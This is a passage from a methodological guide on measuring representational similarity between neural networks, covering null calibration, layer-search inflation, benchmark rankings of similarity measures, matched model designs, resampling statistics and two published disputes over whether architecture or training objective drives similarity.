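Researchers can check for this by listing the inputs with the largest activations in either model, removing the top 1 per cent and then the top 10 per cent from both, and recomputing the score each time. If the score changes a lot, the claim should be about those inputs rather than the whole set. The full score is still not wrong, because large activations are part of how a model works. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the effect by randomly altering the colours of the training images, so networks trained with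 different recipes may differ in their sensitivity to outliers.

### Null calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) introduces a correction for chance similarity that works with any measure. It compares the real score with scores from the same two matrices after shuffling the rows so that they no longer match.

1. Compute the score s between the two models in the usual way.
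2. Shuffle the rows of one model's matrix, so that its representation of a dog may line up with the other model's representation of a car. Recompute the score. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Put the real score and the 200 shuffled ones in ascending order. For a significance level of 5 per cent, the threshold τ is the 191st of these 201 scores.
4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

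calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The researcher also reports a p-value, using the formula from the shuffling test for shared ancestry with these 201 scores.

Suppose two pairs of models both have a raw CKA of 0.60. One pair has wide layers and a threshold of 0.55, so its calibrated score is 0.11. The other has narrow layers and a threshold of 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.56. Neighbour overlap needs less correction because its chance level does not depend on the width of the layers.

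If the inputs come in groups, the researcher should shuffle whole groups, keeping the members of each together. For example, if the inputs include ten frames from each of 100 videos, frames from the same video resemble one another, so shuffling them individually gives a misleading threshold.

A positive calibrated score shows only that the two models respond to the same inputs in a related way, which is also true of two random networks in their early layers. Shuffling breaks the link between the rows, so it removes any similarity due to the pixels from the shuffled scores but not from the real score. Null calibration would therefore probably not have exposed the random ResNets of Cui and colleagues, so a comparison with untrained networks is still necessary.

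### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This raises the result even for unrelated models, since the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. Comparing deeper models gives more chances at a high score, since two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

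Gröger and colleagues proved that the inflation grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs, so going from 144 pairs to 2,304 raises the upper limit by a quarter. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of comparisons but does not remove the inflation. When Gröger and colleagues replaced the activations with random numbers, the best CKA was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

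Choosing the highest score among many layer pairs inflates the result, so the calibration has to include that choice; calibrating each pair separately is not enough. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order to all layers of one model, recomputes the score for every layer pair and keeps the highest. These highest scores supply the threshold. The same method works for other summaries, such as the average of the best ten pairs. Gröger and colleagues used it to re-examine the claim that models converge as they grow.

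Searching for the best layer can also distort a comparison in which the similarity is real. In the vowel study, deep models had many layers to search, but most spectral baselines had only one. Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that this advantage accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin. When they instead took layers at the same relative depth, none of 32 paired comparisons held up. Choosing the layers before computing any scores, or publishing the whole table, is safest. A researcher who does search needs to run the same search on the seed baseline.

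### No measure is best at everything

The most extensive test of similarity measures is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 measures on models for images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Since nobody knows the true similarity of two trained models, *ReSi* uses six tests for which there is a reasonable expected answer. Two check whether models with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy or in predictions. Three check whether the measure can group models by how they were trained: on correct or random labels, with or without a misleading shortcut, or with more or less image or text augmentation. The sixth checks whether nearby layers score as more similar than distant ones.

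CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision models. It is similar to neighbour overlap, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear on at least one of the two lists. The next table gives results from four of the tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | ResNet-18, augmentation | ResNet-18, order of layers | BERT, random labels | BERT, shortcuts |
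|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| RSA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes, scale removed | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Procrustes, scale kept | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| PWCCA | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

RSA was the best of these six on both ResNet tests but not on either BERT test. The two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether they remove the overall scale of the activations, yet one was much better than the other at recognizing BERT models trained on random labels. A paper that reports only "Procrustes distance" therefore omits an important detail. The benchmark used final hidden layers except in the test of layer order, so the rankings may not hold for earlier layers.

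Measures also differ in which differences between models they detect best. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models. Procrustes distance clearly separated trained models from untrained ones, while soft matching, which pairs up individual units, was better at separating convolutional networks from transformers. A comparison of architectures could therefore show a large difference with one of these measures and a small one with the other. CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with how similarly the models behaved, which is a reason to prefer them for claims about behaviour.

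Raw differences on two measures are not comparable. In the vowel study, the gap between pretrained models and spectral features was 0.047 with RSA and 0.012 with Procrustes. But untrained networks scored 0.50 with RSA and 0.83 with Procrustes, which left less room for improvement on Procrustes. It is easier to see whether the measures agree when each gap is expressed as a share of the distance from the untrained networks' score to a perfect score, which gives 9.4 per cent for RSA and 6.7 per cent for Procrustes.

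A sensible comparison uses one measure of overall geometry, such as debiased CKA, and one of local structure, such as neighbour overlap. Agreement between them is reassuring but not conclusive, because they can share a weakness. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) rescaled the units of three well-known image networks without changing their outputs. None of the eight standard measures that returned a value scored the original and rescaled networks as equivalent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating units can push CKA towards zero even when two networks compute the same function.

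### A minimum set of controls

Four controls cover most of these faults, and all of them use only the downloaded files and the probe inputs.

| Control | What to do | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | Repeat the comparison with random starting weights in both architectures | The untrained pair scores almost as high as the trained pair |
| Shuffled inputs | Run the null calibration, including any search over layers | The real score is no higher than the threshold |
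| Two kinds of measure | Use one for overall geometry and one for neighbours | Only one of them shows the difference |
| Two input sets | Use one with broad categories and one with a single category | The difference shrinks or changes direction |

The vowel study illustrates the value of untrained models. Pretrained speech models had a median score of 0.90, while the same kinds of architecture with random weights scored 0.50. A model trained on images, and never on speech, scored 0.33. Without these reference points, a reader might have compared the 0.90 with a baseline of 0.

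A comparison that fails a control can still support a narrower claim. If only neighbour overlap shows a difference, the researcher can say that the two models group individual inputs differently. If the difference appears only among dog photographs, the researcher should limit the claim to those.

A result can pass all four controls and still be confounded by training history. Among the 64 vision models of Ciernik and colleagues, every model trained on ImageNet-21k learned from class labels, and only models trained on images with text used the very largest datasets. A difference between these two groups could exceed anything seen in untrained models, be far above the shuffled scores, and appear with both measures and on both input sets. It could still come from the captions, the amount of data or both, and changing the inputs, layers or measure again would not show which.

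## Isolating one cause with matched models and sound statistics

To find out whether captions or the amount of training data explains the difference between two groups of vision models, a researcher needs models that differ in only one of the two. The four ways to make or approximate this comparison are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Design | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on recorded properties | Scoring many downloaded models | Properties that vary together, and properties nobody recorded |
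| Matched pairs of released models | A long search through documentation | The recipe, the seed and any gaps in the records |
| A released family with a known history | Downloading and storing many checkpoints | Factors that its makers did not vary |
| Training a small family | Hundreds to tens of thousands of GPU-hours | Whether the result holds for large models |

### Two by two

An invented example shows what goes wrong without a matched model. The reference model is a transformer trained with labels.

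| Compared with the reference model | CKA | Drop from the seed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Another transformer trained with labels, new seed | 0.80 | 0 |
| Convolutional network trained with labels | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Transformer trained without labels | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Convolutional network trained without labels | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Suppose the only released models are the reference model and the convolutional network trained without labels. A researcher interested in architecture compares them, gets a score of 0.45, and concludes that the difference in architecture lowers the score by 0.35, when it actually lowers it by 0.10.

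Either of the missing networks would reveal the mistake. Adding a convolutional network trained with labels measures the effect of architecture directly. A transformer trained without labels scores 0.55, so changing the architecture as well lowers the score by only another 0.10. The two estimates agree here because the separate drops sum to the combined drop (0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35), but real drops may not. If changing both had also given 0.55, architecture would matter for models trained with labels but have no further effect once the objective had changed. Scoring the two label-free networks against each other is therefore also useful, because it measures the effect of architecture a second time.

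*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports four results that form a real table of this kind, though for accuracy rather than similarity. Each result is a language model's average score on 11 benchmarks. The models have 1.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two web datasets with one of two procedures.

| | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's procedure | 0.506 | 0.541 |
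| The open-sci-ref procedure | 0.548 | 0.567 |

FineWeb-Edu gives the better model under both procedures. But someone comparing only Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu model (0.541) with the open-sci-ref C4 model (0.548) would conclude that C4 was the better dataset. The gain from FineWeb-Edu is 0.035 under one procedure and 0.019 under the other. Without repeated runs, we can't tell whether the gains differ because the dataset's effect depends on the procedure or because of seed variation.

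### Adjusting for recorded properties

When a study has many models and few matched pairs, regression is the obvious tool. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) applied it to 30 encoders from 24 released models, six of which handle both text and images and have two encoders each. They gave the encoders photographs or their captions, scored all 435 pairs of encoders, and predicted the scores from 15 features. Twelve features are the pair's smaller and larger values for parameter count, depth, width, training images, training text and year of release. The other three record whether the pair compares text with text, text with images, or images with images.

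Scores were higher when both encoders processed text and lower when one processed text and the other images. They also rose with the amount of training data for whichever model had less, and with the release year of the older model. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that representations become less noisy with more data, so the model with less data limits the agreement. The pattern was much the same across three image collections and different regression settings.

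This consistency doesn't show that the regression found the causes, because all the analyses used the same encoders, and some of their properties vary together. All six language models date from 2024 or 2025 and learned from at least two trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. All six image-only models date from 2021 to 2023 and learned from none. Bangachev and colleagues used ridge regression to cope with correlated features. It chooses coefficients β that minimise

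Σ (score − prediction)² + λ Σ β²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Suppose release year and amount of text rose in perfect step, and only the text mattered, with a coefficient of 0.10. The data would fit any two coefficients that add up to 0.10. Ridge regression would give each feature about 0.05, because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. It would split the effect equally for every value of λ, so the false effect of release year would look very stable.

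Errors in the recorded properties are another problem. The study lists 142 million training images for DINOv2 and 2.2 trillion for another image model, BEiT, about 15,000 times as many. The BEiT figure appears to count image fragments rather than whole images. If so, the recorded number of training images partly reflects the choice of unit. The regression also uses the logarithm of each count, which is undefined for a model that saw no text or no images, so the result depends on the value substituted for it.

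No adjustment is possible for properties that nobody recorded. If the true score is βx + γu plus noise, and the regression includes x but not u, the estimated coefficient of x tends to

β + γδ

where δ is the slope of u on x. The error γδ disappears only if u has no effect or is unrelated to x. Adding more pairs does not shrink it.

The regression's 15 features leave out recipe, seed and ancestry, and ancestry probably matters here. The text encoders F2LLM-1.7B and F2LLM-4B match the language models Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B in parameter count, depth, width and amount of training text. This suggests that F2LLM was built from Qwen3, which a weight test could check. Pairs with shared weights would score high on similarity. These pairs are also recent, text-only and trained on the most text of any on the list, so the regression would attribute some of their inherited similarity to those properties.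 Bangachev and colleagues left out same-family pairs for a similar reason in part of a separate experiment on word frequency, but the regression uses all 435 pairs.

A regression like this is still useful for deciding which factors to test with a stronger design.

### Matched pairs from released models

A matched pair consists of two models that differ in one known factor and agree in every other factor the researcher can check. Matching can reverse a conclusion. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023) tested many public vision models on tasks such as classification, object detection and image retrieval. Models trained with labels did best overall, but many of them had trained on larger datasets. Among models with the same architecture and similar amounts of data, self-supervised models did as well or better. These results concern performance, but an unmatched comparison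 of representations could mislead in the same way.

The models in that study nearly fill a two-by-two table of architecture and training objective. They include a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k with DINO, a self-supervised method, and both designs are also available with supervised training. A researcher could use these four models to separate the effects of architecture and objective, after checking that the supervised checkpoints were trained on ImageNet-1k rather than the larger ImageNet-21k. The training recipes would still differ, and Goldblum and colleagues warn that the makers of public checkpoints put different amounts of effort into tuning them. They consider an exact like-for-like comparison infeasible.

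Using several imperfect pairs is safer than relying on one. Suppose five pairs each contain a transformer and a convolutional network, and each pair also differs in one other way, such as training length, augmentation, or batch size. If all five score well below their seed baselines, no single one of these other differences can explain the result. However, the comparison can't rule out a difference that always accompanies architecture. If every transformer was trained with AdamW and every convolutional network with SGD, five pairs would be no better than one at separating the effect of architecture from that of the optimizer.

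The researcher should choose the pairs from the provenance records before computing any scores, because afterwards it is tempting to reject a pair that doesn't fit the pattern.

If only one of the two models being compared has repeated runs, Sellam and colleagues recommend estimating the range of its results and reporting where the other model falls in that range. They advise interpreting the result conservatively, because a single run doesn't show how much the other model's results would vary.

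### Families with a known history

Some research groups train and release families of models specifically for controlled comparisons. These groups have already matched the models, and anyone can compute similarity scores from the checkpoints.

| Family | What varies | What stays fixed | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | Seed | Architecture, data, objective, recipe | 25 |
| DataDecide | 25 text datasets, 14 sizes | Type of architecture, tokens per parameter, rules for setting the recipe | 3 |
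| open-sci-ref-0.02 | Nine text datasets, four sizes | Tokenizer, type of architecture, recipe | No repeated seeds reported |

The MultiBERTs can provide a baseline for how much models differ because of their random seed, but they can't show the effect of anything else. PolyPythias varies both seed and model size. The three DINOv3 models that Raugel and colleagues compared were trained on different types of images, but each type was used with only one seed.

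DataDecide is the best of these families for isolating the effect of data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,050 language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Some of their training datasets differ in a single ingredient, such as the collection Dolma 1.7 with and without computer code. At the largest size, every dataset has three complete runs. The two versions of Dolma therefore give three seed pairs each and nine pairs across versions, enough to calculate a seed baseline for each version and the effect of removing code. Because the number of training tokens stays the same, that effect includes the effect of training on more of the other data.

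Three other datasets mix Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, another web collection, which makes up 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the data. If the data cause the difference, similarity to a pure Dolma model should fall steadily as the share of DCLM rises. A sudden drop at one mixture would suggest that something else went wrong in those runs.

The second and third runs of the smaller DataDecide models stop after 25 per cent of the planned training, so a seed baseline has to compare all three runs at that stage. That baseline may not apply to the finished models.

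The fixed recipe in open-sci-ref may suit some datasets better than others. Nezhurina and colleagues chose it by testing models with 1.3 billion parameters on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, then used it for all nine main datasets. FineWeb-Edu is one of the nine, so it may have an advantage. The tokenizer may also represent some kinds of text more efficiently than others. The researchers note that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral," but they did not tune the recipe for each dataset because the results would then also reflect how thoroughly they had searched for good settings.

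If a model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a low CKA with one trained on another of the nine datasets, the cause could be the text itself or a learning rate that suits only one of the datasets. The comparison supports the claim that changing the dataset changes the representation under the family's recipe. To extend that claim to other recipes, a researcher would have to train on both datasets with a second recipe and check whether the difference persists.

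### Training a small family

Researchers who train the models themselves can vary any factor. For example, in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and a newer design called Fourier neural operators on biological images. They trained every network from scratch, so earlier pretraining could not explain the differences.

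A two-by-two design with three seeds per condition needs twelve runs. In the open-sci-ref project, training a language model with 130 million parameters on 50 billion tokens took 158 A100 GPU-hours, so twelve such runs would take about 1,900. Training one with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens took 5,749 GPU-hours, so twelve would take about 69,000.

Most researchers can therefore afford to train only small models, and findings from these may not hold for large ones. The best evidence on whether they do comes from benchmark accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models trained on them. The ranking correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs, and was wrong for about 60 pairs. Guessing would be right for 50 per cent.

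Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Small models were most informative where repeated runs agreed closely or where the datasets produced very different scores. If a difference in similarity is large compared with the seed baseline, it is probably also more likely to persist at a larger scale, though the study did not test this.

In the open-sci-ref project, six established datasets ranked in nearly the same order at all four model sizes, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the smallest and largest models. When Nezhurina and colleagues added two more datasets, the correlation fell to 0.74, mainly because of MixtureVitae, a dataset with a large share of mathematics, code and instructions. MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine for the smallest models and fourth for the largest, a rise that a single small experiment would not have shown.

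Before training anything, a researcher can use the released DataDecide models to measure how one dataset change affects similarity scores at several model sizes. If the effect is about the same at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, it is reasonable to expect a similar effect at 3 billion. If the effect shrinks with each increase in model size, the small models provide little evidence about the effect in a large one.

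### Why 435 pairs are not 435 observations

Thirty models form 435 pairs, but each model appears in 29 of them. If one model has unusual representations, all 29 of its scores are low together. A simple model of the scores makes the consequence clear. Let the score between models i and j be

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall mean, a_i is model i's tendency to resemble other models, and e_ij is particular to the pair. If a and e vary independently with variances σ_a² and σ_e², the mean score over all pairs of M models has variance

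4σ_a²/M + 2σ_e²/(M(M − 1))

The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows, and it soon dominates. With 30 models and σ_a = σ_e = 0.05, the standard error of the mean is 0.018. Treating the 435 pairwise scores as independent would give 0.004. The 435 scores give only about as much precision as 22 independent ones, and less if some of the models are related.

### Resampling models

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For similarity scores, it has to draw models, not pairs:

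1. Draw 30 models from the 30 with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If some checkpoints share an ancestor, draw whole groups.
2. Collect the scores between the drawn models. Leave out any comparison of a model with its own copy, because its score of 1 would raise the mean.
3. Compute the result of interest, such as the difference between two group means.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

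The probe inputs are also a sample, and ignoring this can make a result look too certain. Sellam and colleagues introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples training runs and test examples together. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT with text in which they had swapped the pronouns. One set of 25 models trained on this text from the start, and another 25 trained on it only in a final stage. The bias score, a correlation across 60 occupations, was 0.064 lower for the models trained on the text from the start.

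| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Anyone who resampled only the runs would have reported a clear effect. In a study of representations, the photographs or sentences correspond to the occupations.

Drawing probe inputs with replacement inflates neighbour overlap, because if a photograph appears twice, each copy is the other's nearest neighbour in every model. Drawing random halves of the input set without replacement avoids this. For a score that behaves like an average, the spread of scores across random halves also approximates the standard error for the full set. The proof behind the Multi-Bootstrap covers only averages over test examples, such as accuracy. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to scores that behave like averages in large samples, so intervals for CKA are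 approximate.

Pairing runs can reveal an effect that seed variation would otherwise hide. The 25 original MultiBERTs had bias scores from 0.1 to 0.7, and after extra training on the swapped text, their scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Although these ranges overlap, Sellam and colleagues compared each model before and after the extra training and found an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001). When a researcher can apply a change to an existing checkpoint, such as a new fine-tuning method, it is best to apply it to checkpoints from several seeds and compare each result with its own starting checkpoint.

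### Shuffling the labels of models

To test whether models of one architecture resemble one another more than they resemble models of another, researchers can subtract the mean similarity score between groups from the mean score within groups. They can then repeatedly shuffle the architecture labels among the models, recompute the difference, and count how often it is at least as large as the difference with the true labels.

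Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a permutation test comparing three transformers with three convolutional networks can't give a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference. Shuffling the labels of the 15 pairs instead would allow 5,005 arrangements and a p-value as low as 0.0002, but that p-value isn't valid because the 15 scores are not independent. With four models in each group, there are 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

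If the models also differ in objective, the researcher should shuffle architecture labels only among models with the same objective. Otherwise, an effect of the objective can be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Even a very small p-value shows only that the labels are associated with similarity, so anything that always accompanies the label could be the cause.

### How one unusual model creates a group difference

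Suppose one convolutional network among the same six models scores 0.40 with each of the others, and every other pair scores 0.70. The mean score between pairs of transformers is 0.70. The three pairs of convolutional networks score 0.70, 0.40 and 0.40, so their mean is 0.50. One network causes the whole difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that transformers converge more than convolutional networks do.

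In the regression study, a low average score for image-only encoders could come largely from one family, masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Their scores with other models were surprisingly low, as they had also been for Huh and colleagues. Two of the six image-only encoders are masked autoencoders, so nine of the 15 possible pairs include at least one.

The simplest check is to recompute the result with each model left out in turn, then with each model family left out in turn. A conclusion that depends on one model should be stated as applying only to that model.

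Asking why the model is unusual before removing it can also be useful. When Bangachev and colleagues converted each encoder's activations into sparse features, a longer list of numbers of which only a few are active for any input, the low scores of the masked autoencoders largely disappeared. These encoders may therefore contain much of the same information as the others, in a form that neighbour overlap on the raw activations does not detect.

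### Splitting the variation between seed, recipe and architecture

If a study includes several seeds, recipes and architectures, it can estimate how much each contributes. Linear CKA is convenient for this, because it is the cosine of the angle between two models' centred tables of inner products. If u and v are those tables, read as long vectors and scaled to length 1, then

1 − CKA = ½ ‖u − v‖²

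Half the squared distance between two independent draws from the same population equals, on average, the population's variance. The shortfall from 1 can therefore be split the same way as a variance.

In an invented study, two architectures, three recipes and three seeds give 18 models and 153 pairs.

| The two models differ in | Pairs | Mean CKA | Shortfall from 1 | Added by the last factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
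| Seed | 18 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Seed and recipe | 54 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Seed, recipe and architecture | 54 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The seed accounts for 44 per cent of the total shortfall of 0.34, the recipe for 21 per cent and the architecture for 35 per cent. The remaining 27 pairs differ in seed and architecture but have the same recipe. If the effects are additive, these pairs should average 1 − 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.73. A clearly different average would mean that the effect of architecture depends on the recipe.

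These shares apply only to the choices in the study. More similar recipes would have made the recipe seem less important. The 0.12 comes from comparing only two architectures, and training more seeds of each would not make it generalize to others.

### How large would a hidden difference have to be?

In a sensitivity check, researchers work out how large the effect of an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn the result, and whether effects of that size are known to occur.

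Suppose a transformer and a convolutional network have the same documented objective and type of data, but their publishers do not say which examples each model was trained on. The pair has a CKA of 0.60, while the seed baseline ranges from 0.74 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.815. Any difference in the training examples would have to account for 0.14 of CKA to explain the gap between the pair and the lowest seed score.

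In experiments by Li and colleagues, removing every common training example lowered the CKA between two CIFAR-100 networks by 0.12. The same absolute drop here would be slightly less than the 0.14 needed to overturn the result, but the same proportional drop would be more than enough. Those networks had a seed baseline of only 0.57, so the drop was 21 per cent of the baseline, and 21 per cent of 0.815 is 0.17. Because there is no way to know which scale is right, the claim about architecture remains doubtful. If the pair had scored 0.40, the hidden difference would have to account for 0.34, which is well beyond the effect of separate training examples on either scale.

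The check depends on which properties are undocumented. If the publishers had not disclosed the labels either, a score of 0.40 would be no safer than 0.60, because Li and colleagues found that changing the labels could move CKA by 0.64. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) notes that in earlier work, training data and objective often mattered more than architecture for how closely models matched brains and behaviour, so an undisclosed objective is a serious alternative to any explanation based on architecture. The experiments by Li and colleagues provide no comparable figure for an undisclosed recipe. The effects of several hidden differences can also add up.

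With groups of models, the calculation also has to include how common the hidden property is in each group. If it raises the score by γ, and is present in a share p₁ of the pairs in one group and p₀ in the other, it creates a difference of

γ (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose pairs of transformers have a CKA score 0.05 higher on average than mixed pairs, and undisclosed overlap in training data might be the reason. If 80 per cent of the transformer pairs and 30 per cent of the mixed pairs have such overlap, the overlap would need to raise CKA by 0.05 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10 to explain the difference. Li and colleagues measured an increase of 0.12 for complete overlap, so this explanation is possible. If the shares are 50 and 30 per cent, the overlap would need to raise CKA by 0.25, about twice what they measured.

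## Two published disputes checked against these controls

Researchers who compare released models disagree about whether architecture or training objective influences a model's representations more, and about whether models become more alike as they get larger. In both disputes, most of the evidence comes from models that differ in several ways at once.

### Architecture or objective

Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, compared ResNets, vision transformers and the image encoders of vision-language models, and concluded that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity. Chanda and Madiraju (2026), in *MOSAIC*, studied pathology models, which turn microscope images of tissue into vectors, and found that training objective had a larger effect than architecture. Pairs with the same kind of objective scored 0.076 higher on average than other pairs, while pairs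 with the same kind of architecture scored 0.051 higher.

Other studies complicate both answers. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) found that pathology models trained with the same kind of objective were not always more similar to each other. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found that self-supervised image models clustered together across architectures. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that the training objective is the most important factor in whether similarities on one image set hold on another.

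None of the five studies reports a seed baseline, and in each of them the factor of interest varies together with something else.

| Study | Models | What varied together |
|---|---|---|
| Sirikova and Chan | ResNets and six transformers | Self-supervision and captions occur only among the transformers |
| Chanda and Madiraju | 12 encoders of small image patches, six in the main comparison | The one convolutional network is also the one supervised model |
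| Mishra and Lotter | Six pathology transformers and one general model | Objective, model size and source of the images |
| Wu and colleagues | 35 image models | Architecture and training recipe |
| Ciernik and colleagues | 64 image models | Objective and training data |

### How much depends on one network

Chanda and Madiraju measured the effect of objective as the mean similarity of encoder pairs with the same kind of objective minus the mean for all other pairs. They measured the effect of architecture the same way. They used two collections of tissue slides, CPTAC and TCGA, at three magnifications and with seven similarity measures, for 42 results in total. The objective effect was positive in all 42 and the architecture effect in 35. These are repeated measurements of the same five or six encoders, so they provide much less evidence than 42 independent results would.

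At the lowest and highest magnifications there were five encoders:

| Encoder | Architecture | Objective | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-H | Vision transformer | Self-supervised | Pathology |
| Prov-GigaPath | Vision transformer | Self-supervised | Pathology |
| CTransPath | Convolutional first layers, then a Swin transformer | Self-supervised | Pathology |
| KEEP | Vision transformer | Images with text | Pathology |
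| ResNet50 | Convolutional | Classification with labels | ImageNet |

UNI2-H and Prov-GigaPath share both architecture and objective, so their similarity score counts equally towards both effects. Which effect is larger therefore depends only on whether CTransPath or KEEP is more similar to these two models. On CPTAC at 20× magnification, CTransPath has a mean linear CKA of 0.637 with them and KEEP has 0.624. Without a seed baseline, there is no way to tell whether this gap of 0.013 is larger than the variation between training seeds.

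Chanda and Madiraju point out that ResNet50 partly confounds objective with architecture. It is also the only encoder that learned from everyday photographs. Their published scores for each pair make it possible to recalculate both effects without it:

| Linear CKA | Objective, all encoders | Objective, without ResNet50 | Architecture, all encoders | Architecture, without ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
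| CPTAC, 5× | 0.098 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| CPTAC, 10× | 0.138 | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| CPTAC, 20× | 0.192 | 0.078 | 0.180 | 0.061 |
| TCGA, 5× | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.002 | −0.013 |
| TCGA, 10× | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.023 | −0.003 |

The table omits TCGA at 20×, where the published effects do not match the published pair scores. On CPTAC, removing one network cuts both effects by more than half. The objective effect stays positive. However, at 5× and 20× only four encoders remain and only KEEP has a different objective, so the result could reflect some other peculiarity of KEEP.

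A permutation test on the original five encoders would not have given a clear answer either, because with only ten possible groupings, its p-value can't fall below 0.1. On CPTAC at 5×, the three self-supervised encoders have a mean similarity of 0.678. CTransPath, KEEP and UNI2-H, which mix objectives and architectures, have a higher mean of 0.692.

ResNet50 also accounts for most of the drop in agreement that Chanda and Madiraju report at higher magnification. Across all five encoders, mean linear CKA on CPTAC falls from 0.609 at 5× to 0.592 at 10× and 0.553 at 20×. Without ResNet50, the remaining pairs average 0.66, 0.68 and 0.64.

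In a second group of four encoders, all self-supervised, only Virchow and Virchow2 have nearly the same architecture, yet they are the least similar pair at 20×, with a linear CKA of 0.318 on CPTAC. The other five pairs score between 0.432 and 0.674. Virchow2 differs from Virchow in having four extra inputs called register tokens, a modified objective and about twice as many training slides. Even so, the result shows that a nearly identical architecture and a similar objective do not guarantee a high score.

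By contrast, CONCH and CONCH v1.5 differ in size but have similarity scores between 0.83 and 0.89. CONCH was trained on 1.17 million image-text pairs and CONCH v1.5 on 1.26 million. If most of those pairs were the same, the shared training data could explain much of the similarity.

### Two studies of the same pathology models

Mishra and Lotter used representational similarity analysis on patches from TCGA. Among the six pathology models, Virchow2 was least similar to UNI2, although both were trained with the self-supervised method DINOv2. CONCH and KEEP were both trained on images and text, but each was most similar to Prov-GigaPath, which was trained on images alone.

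Chanda and Madiraju got a different result for CONCH. On TCGA at 10×, its linear CKA was 0.784 with KEEP and 0.598 with Prov-GigaPath. Their version of representational similarity analysis gave the same order, so CKA can't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies used different patches, and one used Euclidean distance while the other used cosine similarity. Applying both versions of the analysis to the same patches and model revisions would show whether the choice of distance matters.

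Mishra and Lotter found no clear effect of training objective, and their comparison could not have isolated one. Their three image-only models are very large transformers trained on hospital archives, while the three models trained with text are smaller and learned mostly from public sources. Mishra and Lotter call the causes of their results unclear and suggest differences in datasets and hyperparameters as possible causes.

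Mishra and Lotter did rule out one effect of the inputs. Laboratories dye tissue slightly differently, and the models represented patches from the same slide as much closer together than patches from different slides, so a similarity score might have reflected the dye more than the tissue. After adjusting the colours to a common standard, they found that the pattern of similarity between models hardly changed.

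### What the "controlled population" controlled

Wu and colleagues describe their 35 models as a controlled population in which architecture and objective vary while other factors stay fixed. The factor they fixed was the training set, ImageNet-1k, which removes a major confound. But the weights came from torchvision, Torch Hub, the timm library and official repositories, and they do not describe matching the training recipes. The models range from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and recipes changed a great deal over that decade. A difference between old and new architectures may therefore come partly from the optimizer, augmentation or length of training.

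The collection still allows the most useful comparison in this dispute, because it has supervised versions of both ResNet-50 and vision transformers, as well as versions of each trained with two self-supervised methods, DINO and MoCo. When Wu and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet images, the self-supervised ResNets clustered more closely with self-supervised transformers than with supervised ResNets. Neither training images nor architecture can explain this result.

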